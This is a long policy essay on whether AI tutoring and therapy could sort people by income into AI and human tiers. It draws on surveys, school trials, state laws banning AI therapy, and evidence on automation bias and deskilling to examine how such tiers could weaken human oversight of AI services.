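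Concierge medicine is a good guide only where human workers are scarce. When a doctor sells an hour to members, other patients lose that hour. If AI took over enough routine work, or if enough of the workers it displaced moved into teaching and care, a rich family could hire more human attention without taking it from anyone else.

AI differs most from online courses in how fast it can improve. A lecture recorded in 2007 hasn't changed since, and Yoo and colleagues found no sign that Oregon's online charters got better for later groups of pupils. An AI tutor can improve every year without the school doing anything, so a bad result from 2024 may be a poor guide to the tutor a child will use in 2030. But improvement alone doesn't necessarily remove the premium for humans, since people paid more and more for concerts even as recordings went from scratchy cylinders to near-perfect sound.

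Adding a user also costs far less with AI. Even at full scale, Figlio's online course would have cost $135 per student before paying the professor, and the for-profit college still needed a professor for every class. The cheapest tutor in StudentBench used about 7 cents of computing per session. Recorded music is the better precedent, since adding a listener costs almost nothing and access became nearly universal. It is also the case where human workers lost the most jobs. A school has little reason to risk a bad result for the small savings from moving a class online, but it might take that risk to save most of a teacher's salary.

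Finally, AI can respond to individual students. Education Next's *Promises and Pitfalls of Online Education* notes that the vast majority of online courses copied the classroom, even though software could already diagnose why a student was making a mistake. A tutor that detects confusion and slows down might help the students who lost most from online courses, so AI will not necessarily repeat those losses. But it can adapt only to students who use it, and many of the children left alone with a reading tutor never used it.

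## Who gets AI and who gets a person today?

The clearest sign so far of sorting by income comes from American teenagers' homework. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17, and a parent of each, conducted in autumn 2025. Teenagers who used chatbots for schoolwork said how much of it they did with a chatbot's help.

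| Household income | Teenagers who do all or most schoolwork with a chatbot's help | Margin of error (points) | Parents who ever talk with their teenager about chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $30,000 | 20% | ±7.9 | 43% |
| $30,000 to $74,999 | 15% | ±5.9 | 50% |
| $75,000 or more | 7% | ±4.2 | 56% |

The gap between the richest and poorest groups is unlikely to be due to chance, although the poorest group included only 300 teenagers. But it is weaker evidence of a two-tier system than it looks. Korchevskyi uses it to support his forecast, writing that one in five of the poorest teenagers do "all or almost all" of their homework with chatbots. Pew's figure also includes those who answered "most". Of all the teenagers surveyed, 3 per cent chose "all or almost all" and 7 per cent chose "most".

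"Help" could mean anything from checking one answer to writing a whole essay, and Pew didn't ask how much teaching these teenagers got from people. Teenagers who use a chatbot for every assignment may have as many lessons with a human teacher as anyone else, and the chatbot may be doing what a parent or paid tutor does in a richer home. 18 per cent of Black teenagers and 16 per cent of Hispanic teenagers relied on chatbots this heavily, compared with 6 per cent of white teenagers, but the published figures don't separate race from income.

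Chatbot use of any kind may be more common in richer homes. Among parents earning $75,000 or more, 54 per cent said their teenager used chatbots, compared with 42 per cent of those earning under $30,000. Parents' reports are unreliable, though, since only 51 per cent of all parents said their teenager used chatbots, while 64 per cent of teenagers said they did.

Relying on a chatbot for homework can leave pupils worse prepared for exams, as happened in the Turkish trial of plain ChatGPT. *Wealthy parents are buying their kids $75,000 AI schooling with guardrails* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a study of 26,811 Chinese pupils in which AI use raised homework scores by 18 per cent and lowered exam scores by 20 per cent. If the same happens in America, the poorest teenagers have the most to lose, and their parents are the least likely to have discussed chatbots with them.

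### Which schools guide their pupils

Schools could make up for some of that, but poorer districts have been slower to train their teachers in AI. By autumn 2024, 67 per cent of low-poverty American districts had offered such training, compared with 39 per cent of high-poverty ones, according to a RAND report covered by Education Week (2025). Based on districts' plans, RAND projected that by autumn 2025 nearly all low-poverty districts and about six in ten high-poverty ones would have offered it.

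For *AI Diffusion Gaps*, Campos and Singleton (2026) surveyed 1,254 American school principals between December 2025 and February 2026 and scored each school on how far it had integrated AI, counting its policies, training, tutoring software and encouragement of pupils. Schools with more disadvantaged pupils scored slightly lower. A school one standard deviation more disadvantaged than average would rank at about the 46th or 47th percentile instead of the 50th. District size accounted for about a third of this gap among public schools, perhaps because a large district can write one policy and apply it in all its schools.

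The gap between public and private schools was several times larger and in the opposite direction. Private schools scored about 0.39 standard deviations below ordinary public schools, after adjusting for other differences. So paying for a school doesn't usually buy a child more AI and may buy less, as Bowles and Cooperman suggested when they wrote about rich parents avoiding screens. But the sample included only 143 private schools, and the survey doesn't show why they scored lower.

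AI has mostly not taken over teaching, even in schools that use it a lot. About 90 per cent of principals said their teachers were using AI by June 2025, mainly to plan lessons and do paperwork. Three quarters of schools had no contract for AI tutoring software, and Campos and Singleton found little evidence that AI was replacing classroom instruction.

Many teachers have to work out for themselves how to use AI for one-to-one teaching or tutoring. In a Gallup survey of 2,069 public school teachers in early 2026, 69 per cent had received no guidance on this, according to Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*. Teachers in higher-income schools were somewhat more likely to get guidance, though it was mostly informal.

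Ezell was right that richer public schools are ahead in preparing adults to use AI, and Korchevskyi was right that poorer teenagers rely on it more. Both can be true because a chatbot is free to anyone with a phone, while a school has to spend time and money to train a teacher.

### AI tutoring from the government

The UK government plans to target AI tutors at poorer pupils. In *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*, published in January 2026, ministers say they aim to offer something similar to private tutoring to pupils who can't afford it. They say the tools will complement face-to-face teaching, not replace it. The tools will be free to pupils, according to Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners*.

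In April the UK government invited companies to bid for £300,000 each to develop and test AI tutoring tools. *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* required testing in schools under teacher supervision and covered English, maths, science and languages for pupils aged about 13 to 15. The January plan had counted three year groups in its estimate of 450,000 pupils a year, and the April plan kept that estimate despite dropping one of them.

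Teachers' role after the tests is less certain. Kenney (2026), in *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools*, reports that eight suppliers are still involved, with a consulting firm replacing Google, but that the government has said little about whether the tools will be chatbots or how closely teachers will have to supervise them. One supplier is Medly, whose tutor did better than independent revision in the English trial.

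A government might choose AI to save money. Eight awards of £300,000 come to £2.4 million. At £30 an hour, that would pay for 80,000 hours of human tutoring, or about 11 minutes for each of 450,000 pupils. Running the software will cost extra, but £2.4 million would not come close to paying for weekly human tutoring for these pupils.

Whether the British AI tutoring tools add to human help depends on the comparison year. England subsidised human tutoring after the pandemic through its National Tutoring Programme, which ended in 2024. A free AI tutor is extra help compared with what pupils had in 2025, but some pupils will still have their classroom teachers and an AI tutor where they might have had a human tutor in 2023.

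The American policy makes no similar promise about teachers. The U.S. Department of Education's *Final Priority and Definitions* (2026), which took effect in May, lists uses of AI that the department may favour when it awards grants. They include tutoring and support for gifted pupils as well as those who are behind, so the policy isn't aimed only at the poor or struggling. The list also includes training for teachers, but none of the listed uses requires a teacher to be present while a pupil works with AI.

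Some members of the public warned the department that AI would reduce the time pupils spend with teachers. The department agreed that pupils' connection with teachers was important and said families and educators were best placed to weigh the benefits of AI against pupils' well-being, but it made no changes in response.

In *The US Department of Education Just Finalized Its AI in Education Priority*, Bailey (2026) explains that the education secretary can choose how to use the priority in each grant competition. The secretary can require applicants to meet it, give them extra points if they do, simply invite them to meet it, or leave it out. Bailey notes that the priority is not a mandate or a new programme, and it does not instruct anyone to replace people with AI. States may set stricter limits. Bailey counts twelve state bills introduced in 2026 in response to concerns about digital tools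 replacing teacher-led instruction.

### Paying $75,000 for lessons from AI

AI teaching is also sold to wealthy families. At Alpha School, a chain of American private schools, AI software teaches core subjects for two hours each morning. Pupils spend the afternoon in workshops on skills such as public speaking. Adults called guides get to know the pupils and motivate them, but don't plan lessons or mark homework, according to Osmonbekov. Tuition at most campuses is $40,000 to $75,000 a year, about three to six times what OECD governments spend per pupil on average.

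Alpha's guides generally aren't trained educators, according to Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?*. So these parents pay a great deal for a school that has largely removed the part of a teacher's job that Korchevskyi expects to become scarce and expensive. New York offers an example that runs opposite to the usual forecast that richer families will get human teachers while others get AI. The city has announced a one-year ban on generative AI for public school pupils up to eighth grade, while Osmonbekov interviewed a venture capitalist whose eight-year-old daughter attends Alpha's campus there.

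But much of what Alpha's families pay for is adults, classmates and somewhere to spend the afternoon. Two hours of AI tutoring a day for 180 days would cost about $25 in computing at the price of the cheapest tutor in StudentBench. Alpha's own software surely costs more, and its principal, Joe Liemandt, has put $1 billion into the school and its platform. Axios' *AI-powered Alpha Schools expands to 50 campuses* (2026) reports the company's claim that its model reduces screen time and increases human interaction.

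Alpha is closest to Pugh's binary model, which leaves the thinking to machines and the feeling to humans. It suggests human attention could become a premium good without human instruction becoming one. But Alpha has only a little over 1,200 pupils, and it is unusual among private schools, which mostly lag behind public schools in using AI.

Nobody outside Alpha can tell how well its teaching works. The company says its pupils score in the top 1 to 2 per cent nationally, but it hasn't released the data, and children whose parents can pay $40,000 would probably score well elsewhere. Carl Hendrick, one of Alpha's learning scientists, argues that the quality of teachers varies enormously within ordinary schools, and that software can give every pupil good instruction at once. If he is right, the software would most help children who now have the worst teachers, and many of those children are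 poor.

Early results with poorer children are bad. The Texas Tribune (2026) and ProPublica examined a publicly funded charter school in Austin that adopted Alpha's platform. The share of pupils passing state tests rose from 19 to 21 per cent, while the share working at grade level fell from 10 per cent to zero. An Alpha leader had told Texas officials that 50 to 60 per cent were passing. At an Alpha charter school in Arizona, the company had predicted that after a year 65 per cent of pupils would be proficient in English and 60 per cent in maths. Preliminary results were 28 and 10 per cent.

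These numbers show that results from $40,000 schools are a poor guide to what a public school would get. They don't prove that the software failed, because the Austin school was facing closure before Alpha arrived and the Arizona scores have no comparison group. Huriya Jabbar, an education professor whom Osmonbekov interviewed, expects poorer schools to struggle to copy the model because they lose teachers so often. A teacher trained to run AI lessons may leave a year later.

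Alpha may reach more ordinary families anyway. In 2025 Texas rejected its application to run charter schools, but most of its private campuses there have since joined the state's voucher programme, which lets selected families spend public money on private schooling. Before admitting them, officials checked that each school was accredited, had operated for two years and gave annual tests, but not whether its pupils were learning. Alpha is also testing versions of its model in three public schools, two in Houston and one in Springfield, Massachusetts, which should give a better idea of how it works with a broader mix of children.

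### Who turns to a chatbot for support

There is much less evidence on who uses AI for therapy. In Pew's survey, 12 per cent of teenagers had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. The share was 21 per cent among Black teenagers and 8 per cent among white teenagers.

McClain and colleagues also asked parents whether they would be comfortable with their teenager using a chatbot for emotional support. Thirty per cent of those with household incomes under $30,000 said yes, compared with 16 per cent of middle-income parents and 18 per cent of those earning $75,000 or more. But poorer parents were less comfortable than richer ones with a teenager using a chatbot to look things up (67 against 83 per cent) or for fun. One plausible reason they were more accepting of chatbots for emotional support is that they can't afford a therapist. These are parents' opinions about their children, though,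 and don't show which adults or teenagers use chatbots in place of a therapist.

Insurance probably matters as much as income in determining who gets a human therapist. More than a third of American psychologists don't accept insurance, so a family that can pay $150 a session can have both a therapist and a chatbot, while a family that depends on insurance may wait months with only the chatbot. The poorer family would seem keen on AI therapy even if it would much rather see a person.

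A health service can also use AI as the first step in care without sorting patients by income. Many of the National Health Service's talking therapy clinics in England use a chatbot from Limbic to ask patients about their symptoms when they refer themselves. Rich and poor patients get the same chatbot, and a clinician then assesses them. An insurer that made patients spend two months with a chatbot before it would pay for a therapist would sort them by income, because anyone with enough money could skip the two months.

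In elder care, the main division is still between families who can pay a carer and families who provide the care themselves. The use of care robots doesn't seem to depend closely on residents' incomes, at least in Japan's price-controlled nursing homes.

### Replacing someone or reaching someone

Whether an AI tutor leaves a child better or worse off depends on what the child would have had without it.

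| Person | Most likely alternative | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Teenager with no tutor and nobody at home who can explain algebra | Working alone | Reaches someone who had nobody |
| Pupil whose school adopts AI lessons run by guides | Lessons from a teacher | Replaces a teacher's instruction |
| Patient who will see a therapist in three months | Waiting | Fills a gap, then adds to human care |
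| Patient whose clinic takes them off the list because they have a chatbot | A therapist, eventually | Replaces a therapist |

The last two patients may use the same software and rate it equally. A survey that only counts users would count them the same way, so a rise in AI therapy among poorer people could mean that more of them are getting help or that fewer are seeing a human therapist.

Shortages make the first kind of case more common. According to Korchevskyi, UNESCO estimates that the world will need 44 million more teachers by 2030, only 4.8 million of them in Europe and North America. He puts the number of unfilled teaching posts in the United States at 56,000. That equals less than 2 per cent of the teaching workforce in American public schools, which employ more than three million teachers.

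But a shortage of teachers can leave children in larger classes rather than without a teacher. A school with 400 pupils that needs ten teachers and can find only five will probably put 80 children in each class. An AI tutor could then give each child some individual help, as Gemini did in Sierra Leone, where a teacher still ran the lesson. The tutor would replace teachers only if the government used it as a reason to stop looking for the other five.

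The shortage is more extreme in therapy. There are an estimated 1,600 American patients for every available provider, so most can't get weekly therapy from a person any time soon, no matter who pays for it.

Where wages are low, a human tutor may be cheaper than an AI one. Suppose a tutor charges $2 an hour and teaches four children together, so an hour costs each family 50 cents. An AI tutor might use 7 cents of computing in that hour, but it also needs a device and a connection. A $90 tablet that lasts three years and a $5 monthly data plan together cost $90 a year, or 90 cents an hour for a child who studies for 100 hours. The AI lesson then costs 97 cents, nearly twice as much as the human one. If two children share the tablet, as pupils did in Sierra Leone, the prices are about equal. A family that already owns a phone with spare data would pay far less for AI, but a human tutor could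 still be cheaper for a family that has neither.

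## What would two tiers do to human oversight of AI?

An AI tutor that explains fractions badly can give the same bad explanation to thousands of children before anyone notices. Human oversight means people can check what an AI system does and correct or stop it when it makes errors. A professional can check single cases, as when a therapist reads a chatbot's message before sending it. An institution can audit a whole service, for example by testing what pupils remember a month after using a tutor. A society also has to keep enough skilled teachers, therapists and nurses to judge whether the checks and audits are any good.

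Professionals who check cases one at a time can't replace an audit. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes software that warned American doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it before anyone had tested it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could notice a false alarm but not how often the software failed.

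A good enough test can sometimes make it unnecessary to check each case. Sánchez also describes an AI system that looks for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reviewing each result. In a trial with 900 people, it correctly identified 87.2 per cent of those with the disease and 90.7 per cent of those without it. But such a test needs correct answers that a specialist can confirm, and there is no such answer for how to reply to a grieving patient.

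### A teacher behind every message

The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, tested very close human supervision of an AI tutor with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools. The pupils used Eedi, an online maths platform, in their normal lessons. Those who got a question wrong received either a prewritten hint or a chat with a tutor. A human tutor wrote the messages in about half of the chats. In the rest, Google's LearnLM drafted them, and a tutor edited each one until they would have been happy to send it as their own. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers.

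The tutors approved 76.4 per cent of LearnLM's drafts unchanged or after changing one or two characters, often to remove an emoji. Pupils answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2 per cent of the time after a supervised AI chat, 60.7 per cent after a chat with a human alone and 56.2 per cent after a hint. The true difference between the two kinds of chat could plausibly range from 1.4 points in favour of the human tutors to 12.4 points in favour of the AI.

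The tutors rarely had to correct the maths. About 44 per cent of their edits changed the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after the pupil had lost patience. Another 20 per cent changed the tone. One tutor wanted to greet a pupil she had already helped twice, which LearnLM couldn't do because it had no record of earlier chats. Reviewers found only five factual errors and nothing harmful among 3,617 drafts. However, they looked for errors in the drafts tutors had changed, so they could have missed mistakes tutors had approved.

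A supervisor who looked only for wrong answers would have missed most of what the tutors supervising LearnLM fixed. We don't know how much the tutors' edits helped pupils learn, because no group used LearnLM unsupervised.

After the trial, six tutors took part in a small simulation with others playing the pupils. With LearnLM drafting, they could handle 3.5 chats at once instead of 2.3. But each chat took longer, so the number they completed per hour rose only from 35 to about 41, and the estimated cost of a chat fell from £1.00 to 86p. Computing accounted for less than half a penny of the 86p, and the tutor's time for the rest. Checking every message therefore keeps AI tutoring nearly as expensive as human tutoring, while dropping the checks would cut the cost by more than 99 per cent. A school with a tight budget would be strongly tempted to give each supervisor more pupils.

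### From ten pupils to a thousand

Suppose, as an invented example, that each pupil receives an AI message every two minutes, and one message in 1,000 contains a serious mistake. A supervisor needs ten seconds to read and judge a message, so she can read 360 an hour. She picks messages at random and catches every mistake in the ones she reads.

| Pupils per supervisor | AI messages an hour | Time available for each | Share she can read | Mistakes caught an hour | Mistakes missed an hour |
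|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 12 seconds | 100% | 0.3 | 0 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 1.2 seconds | 12% | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 0.12 seconds | 1.2% | 0.4 | 29.6 |

With 1,000 pupils, the supervisor works just as hard as she did with ten and catches slightly more mistakes, but almost 99 per cent of the AI's mistakes reach a child. A school could still truthfully say that a qualified teacher supervises its AI tutor.

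She can no longer protect each pupil, but she can audit the service. She reads 3,600 messages in ten hours. If 36 of them are impatient or confusing, the true rate is probably between 0.7 and 1.3 per cent. Her estimate would be about as precise if the service had a million pupils, so one person can audit a service too large to check case by case.

Random samples are much worse at finding rare dangers. If a chatbot encouraged self-harm in one message out of 100,000, her 3,600 messages would have less than a 4 per cent chance of including an example.

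### Trusting the machine too much

Real supervisors also miss mistakes in messages they do read. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, even when other information contradicts it. In an experiment described by Sánchez, 27 radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced readers, and from 82 to 46 per cent even among the most experienced.

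The researchers had made up the suggestions, which were wrong far more often than those of real medical software, and no patient's health depended on the answers. The fall in accuracy may therefore be smaller in practice. But someone supervising an AI tutor that is right 999 times in 1,000 has even more reason to stop looking closely.

An AI system can also mislead people by failing to raise an alarm. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined scans with and without AI. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed was 71 per cent without it and 39 per cent with it. A therapist might likewise pay less attention to a conversation that an AI system hasn't marked as risky.

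Training may not solve the problem. Forty-four doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them deliberately wrong advice. The study had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

Some of this is ordinary trust in advice. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. But a human expert advises a limited number of doctors, while a popular AI system could mislead thousands of supervisors in the same way.

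People can also reject good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors who could consult GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The researchers didn't establish why the doctors gained so little, but the result suggests that giving a human the final say can make the answer worse. Better models could widen the gap between AI alone and doctors who use it.

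### Do professionals lose their skills?

Professionals who rely on AI every day might become worse at working without it. Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence of this, conducted at four Polish centres and published in 2025. It looked at colonoscopies, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In the three months before the centres introduced it, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4 per cent in the colonoscopies they still did without AI.

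The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors. It only compared two periods, so differences in patients or season may explain some of the fall.

A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI, and measured how often they found a polyp (a growth) at least 5 millimetres across.

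| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group from before AI to after it. Some of the less experienced doctors did few colonoscopies in the last period, so the study could have missed a modest change.

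Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured how they worked without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. A temporary loss would still be a problem if the AI failed suddenly, but a less serious one than a permanent loss.

Teaching and therapy may be different, because spotting a growth on a screen has little in common with explaining algebra. Three of the five tutors interviewed after the British trial said they had learned from supervising LearnLM, for instance by seeing new ways to explain a topic. So far there is little reason to expect experienced teachers who work with AI to forget how to teach.

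*Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a paper about lung specialists, defines deskilling as a decline in skills that clinicians already had. A two-tier system could also mean that fewer people learn those skills in the first place.

### How two tiers could weaken oversight

Two tiers might weaken oversight by drawing skilled people away from AI services. If wealthy families pay the most for human attention, the best teachers and therapists will tend to work for them. The AI tier will have lower-paid staff, so the people most able to recognise a bad explanation or a missed suicide risk will see the fewest AI conversations.

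Some indirect evidence supports this step. Many American psychologists have stopped accepting insurance, and concierge doctors have left most of their patients to serve those who pay a membership fee. But nobody has measured whether cheap AI services have less skilled supervisors than expensive ones. Skilled professionals in the human tier may also use AI heavily. A private therapist who reads her clients' conversations with a chatbot between sessions could learn more about the chatbot's faults than someone monitoring 1,000 strangers.

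Beginners train on routine work, which AI is likely to take over first. In the Swedish trial of online therapy, for example, psychology students wrote much of the human feedback, and an AI drafted the same kind of feedback for other patients. If clinics gave all of this work to AI, students would lose a chance to practise.

Companies have been hiring fewer beginners in some jobs exposed to AI, but there is no comparable evidence yet for teachers, therapists or carers, whose employers mostly complain of staff shortages. This step is plausible but untested.

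If training did shrink, the effect would be slow. A profession of 1,000 people who each work for 40 years would stay the same size if 25 people joined each year to replace the 25 who retired. If only half as many joined, it would have 875 members after ten years, 750 after twenty and 500 after forty. For the first twenty years, the members' average experience would rise, so the profession might look stronger. Once employers noticed a shortage, they would need years to train replacements.

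Five hundred people might still be enough to oversee the AI services. If each had to check every message for ten pupils, they could supervise only 5,000 pupils, but a few dozen could audit services used by millions. Training new professionals matters more for oversight if more of the work is checking individual cases.

Finally, two tiers could make it harder to compare AI teaching with human teaching. Researchers could judge LearnLM against human tutors because the same pupils chatted with both, and they could see how far pupils in online charter schools had fallen behind because similar children still attended ordinary schools. If nearly all poorer children learned from AI, researchers could compare a new AI tutor only with an older one, and a gradual decline in what children learn might come to seem normal.

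It is well established that having humans to compare AI against is valuable, but not that this comparison will disappear. Most schools using AI still have teachers, and no country has removed teachers from the schools that poorer children attend.

### Could a small human tier be enough?

A simple trial comparing an AI tutor with human teachers needs about 400 pupils in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the low end of what intensive human tutoring usually adds. It needs more if it assigns whole classes together. Even a country with five million pupils could therefore maintain a useful comparison by keeping a few thousand with human teachers.

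But researchers would have to choose those pupils at random. Children from rich families would be a poor comparison group, because they would probably score higher with either kind of teaching. A government would have to offer some places with human teachers by lottery to families who couldn't otherwise afford them.

Supporters of AI services can also point out that private human service has never had much oversight. A private tutor usually leaves no record of what she said, and may explain fractions badly for 30 years. The British trial recorded every LearnLM draft and every edit. With records like these, an auditor could search a year of lessons for one mistaken explanation and find every child who received it. Patients would have good reasons to object to a similar search of their therapy sessions, but an auditor could examine a sample with names removed.

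Records help only if someone independent examines them. Hospitals already had the patient data that exposed the sepsis software's flaws, but they used the software widely before anyone independent had tested it. An AI company might also refuse to share conversations that make its product look bad.

AI can also help with the reviewing. In the Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women described by Sánchez, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard system of two human readers, and reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent. To measure these differences, the trial needed a human service for comparison.

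In the invented tutoring example, suppose a second AI system flagged 300 of the 30,000 messages sent each hour, including 24 of the 30 with serious mistakes. The supervisor could read all 300 in 50 minutes and catch 24 mistakes an hour instead of about one every three hours. The other six would still reach pupils, and she might be less likely to look for them, like the British readers whose AI had missed a cancer. If both AI systems had learned from similar data, they might also miss the same kinds of mistakes.

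An employer could test whether supervisors are still paying attention by adding deliberate mistakes to the work they review, as airports do with fake weapons in X-ray images. Sánchez proposes studying two other possible warning signs in medicine: how often clinicians overrule the AI, and how well they perform without it. The first can be hard to interpret, because a supervisor who never overrules an AI tutor may have stopped reading its work or may have an excellent tutor.

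### Laws that require a human

Illinois has gone further than requiring supervision. Its 2025 law, *Public Act 104-0054*, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for work such as scheduling, billing and keeping notes, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, make treatment decisions on its own or detect emotions. They must review and approve any treatment plan it produces. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

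The Illinois law appears to bar therapists from offering a chatbot like Therabot as part of treatment, even if clinicians monitor its replies. But it exempts self-help materials that are open to the public and don't claim to offer therapy. Depending on how the state interprets that exemption, people could still discuss their depression with a general-purpose chatbot that no therapist monitors.

By November 2026, seven states had such bans, according to Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026). Illinois and Nevada came first, followed by Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The laws differ considerably. Tennessee's covers AI systems that present themselves as qualified mental health professionals, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026), while Vermont's stops AI from delivering mental health services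 independently. Vermont General Assembly's *H.816* (2026) would originally have banned offering services that used AI "in whole or in part".

Maine allows professionals to use AI for administration and limited supporting tasks, but the AI may not communicate therapeutically or interact with patients on its own, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Patients must also consent before a therapist uses AI to record a session. Utah is more permissive and allows mental health chatbots that make proper disclosures, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*.

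California's legislature passed a similar ban almost unanimously. The bill would have prohibited companies from offering therapy through companion chatbots and limited how therapists could use AI, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor's desk*. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records that the governor vetoed it on 30 September.

The same governor had just approved a law requiring independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots used by minors. The law also lets children harmed by a violation, or their parents, sue. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that California also became the third state, after Connecticut and Virginia, to create a system for independent organisations to verify AI.

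In schools, the usual legal tool is the "teacher of record", the teacher officially responsible for a class and its marks. Requiring this teacher to be human prevents a school from listing a chatbot, but it doesn't guarantee that the human does much teaching. One person could be the teacher of record for 1,000 pupils and see about 1 per cent of their AI lessons, as in the invented example. A limit on pupils per teacher would protect human attention more directly, as Japan's minimum staffing rule does in nursing homes.

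The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that a human overseer can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with suitable training and authority. The act mentions automation bias, but it sets no general limit on how many cases one person may oversee.

In education, high-risk uses include deciding who gets into a school and assessing what pupils have learned. An AI tutor that only explains fractions might not count as high-risk. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 for listed uses such as marking exams, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

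### Protection or a higher price?

Rules that require a human also protect workers' jobs, and some politicians say so. National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025) quotes an official statement that the Illinois law aims to protect patients from unqualified AI products and to protect the jobs of the state's therapists. In California, the head of a therapists' association supported the vetoed bill in a press release from the Office of Senator Padilla, its sponsor, arguing that chatbots can miss emotional cues, worsen psychotic episodes or simply tell clients they are right.

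Her members would gain from less competition, but she may still be right about the risks. Protecting their jobs might also help preserve the skills that oversight needs. McGurk and Khachaturov use the term "accountability labor" for work that people value because a human takes responsibility for it. They expect laws to preserve some of this work even when AI can do the task. They also warn of "liability laundering". A company could pay a supervisor to take the blame for thousands of AI decisions that she had no time to check.

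A ban on AI therapy could protect some patients and harm others, depending on what help they would get instead. If an insurer wants to replace a patient's weekly therapist with a chatbot, a ban may let the patient keep the therapist. But a patient who can't afford a therapist still won't have one under a ban. They might go without help, or use a general chatbot that has had less testing for therapy than the banned product.

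The harm to the second patient may be modest, since in trials the average effect of AI therapy on depression is small and uncertain. The evidence that the bans prevent harm is also limited. Most took effect only in 2026, and researchers would have to compare states with and without them to see whether more people found a therapist or only lost access to a chatbot.

The bans could also make it harder to collect better evidence. A later bill in the Illinois General Assembly proposed a limited exemption for research, on the grounds that it could advance knowledge without weakening consumer protection. Without such an exemption, researchers may struggle to compare a supervised chatbot with human therapy in the states most worried about chatbots.

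A rule that requires a human to approve every message allows AI but keeps most of the cost of human service. At the prices in the LearnLM simulation, a family would pay 86p for a supervised chat, while the computing for an unsupervised one could cost less than a penny. Families who could afford a human tutor would save 14p a chat, but those who could afford only the unsupervised version would get nothing unless the government paid.

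Audits cost far less per user for a large service than for a small one. If a thorough audit costs $500,000 a year, a company with a million users would spend 50 cents per user, while one with 2,000 users would spend $250. Mandatory audits could therefore drive out small providers, including local clinics that build their own tools, and leave the AI tier to a few large companies. A government could avoid this by paying for the audits itself, which would also stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors.

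## Would the public still pay for human service and press for quality?

Governments pay for human teachers and independent audits only while enough voters want them to. A two-tier system could weaken public pressure for both, because the people best at complaining would no longer use public services.

The economist Albert Hirschman described this problem in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Dissatisfied customers can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. He used these ideas to explain why Nigeria's railways stayed so bad despite competition from lorries for freight. Public money covered the railways' losses, and the customers who would have complained loudest had already switched to lorries. Loyalty can help a service because loyal customers stay long enough to complain.

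Schools have customers like these too. Econlib's *School Vouchers and the Inverse-Hirschman Scenario* describes parents who vote in school board elections, call teachers with concerns, and alert other parents when quality falls. These are also the parents most likely to leave for a better private school.

Suppose a school has 100 families, 20 of whom watch its quality closely. In a typical term, half of those 20 complain, as do two of the other 80, so the head teacher hears 12 complaints. If 15 of the watchful families leave, the head can expect only four or five. Complaints have then fallen by more than 60 per cent, though only 15 per cent of families have left, and it may look as if parents have become happier.

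What happens next depends on how the school is funded. If funding follows the pupils, the school loses 15 per cent of its income, which may worry the head more than any letter of complaint. If the school gets a fixed grant, it has fewer children to teach, fewer complaints and the same budget. A clinic with a fixed budget would be in the same position if its most demanding patients left for private therapists.

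### When the rich leave but keep paying

When some people leave a public service, those who stay can also benefit. Besley and Coate (1991), in *Public provision of private goods and the redistribution of income*, showed how a modest public service can move money from rich to poor. They assumed that richer households want higher quality, that each household uses either the public or the private version, and that everyone pays the tax.

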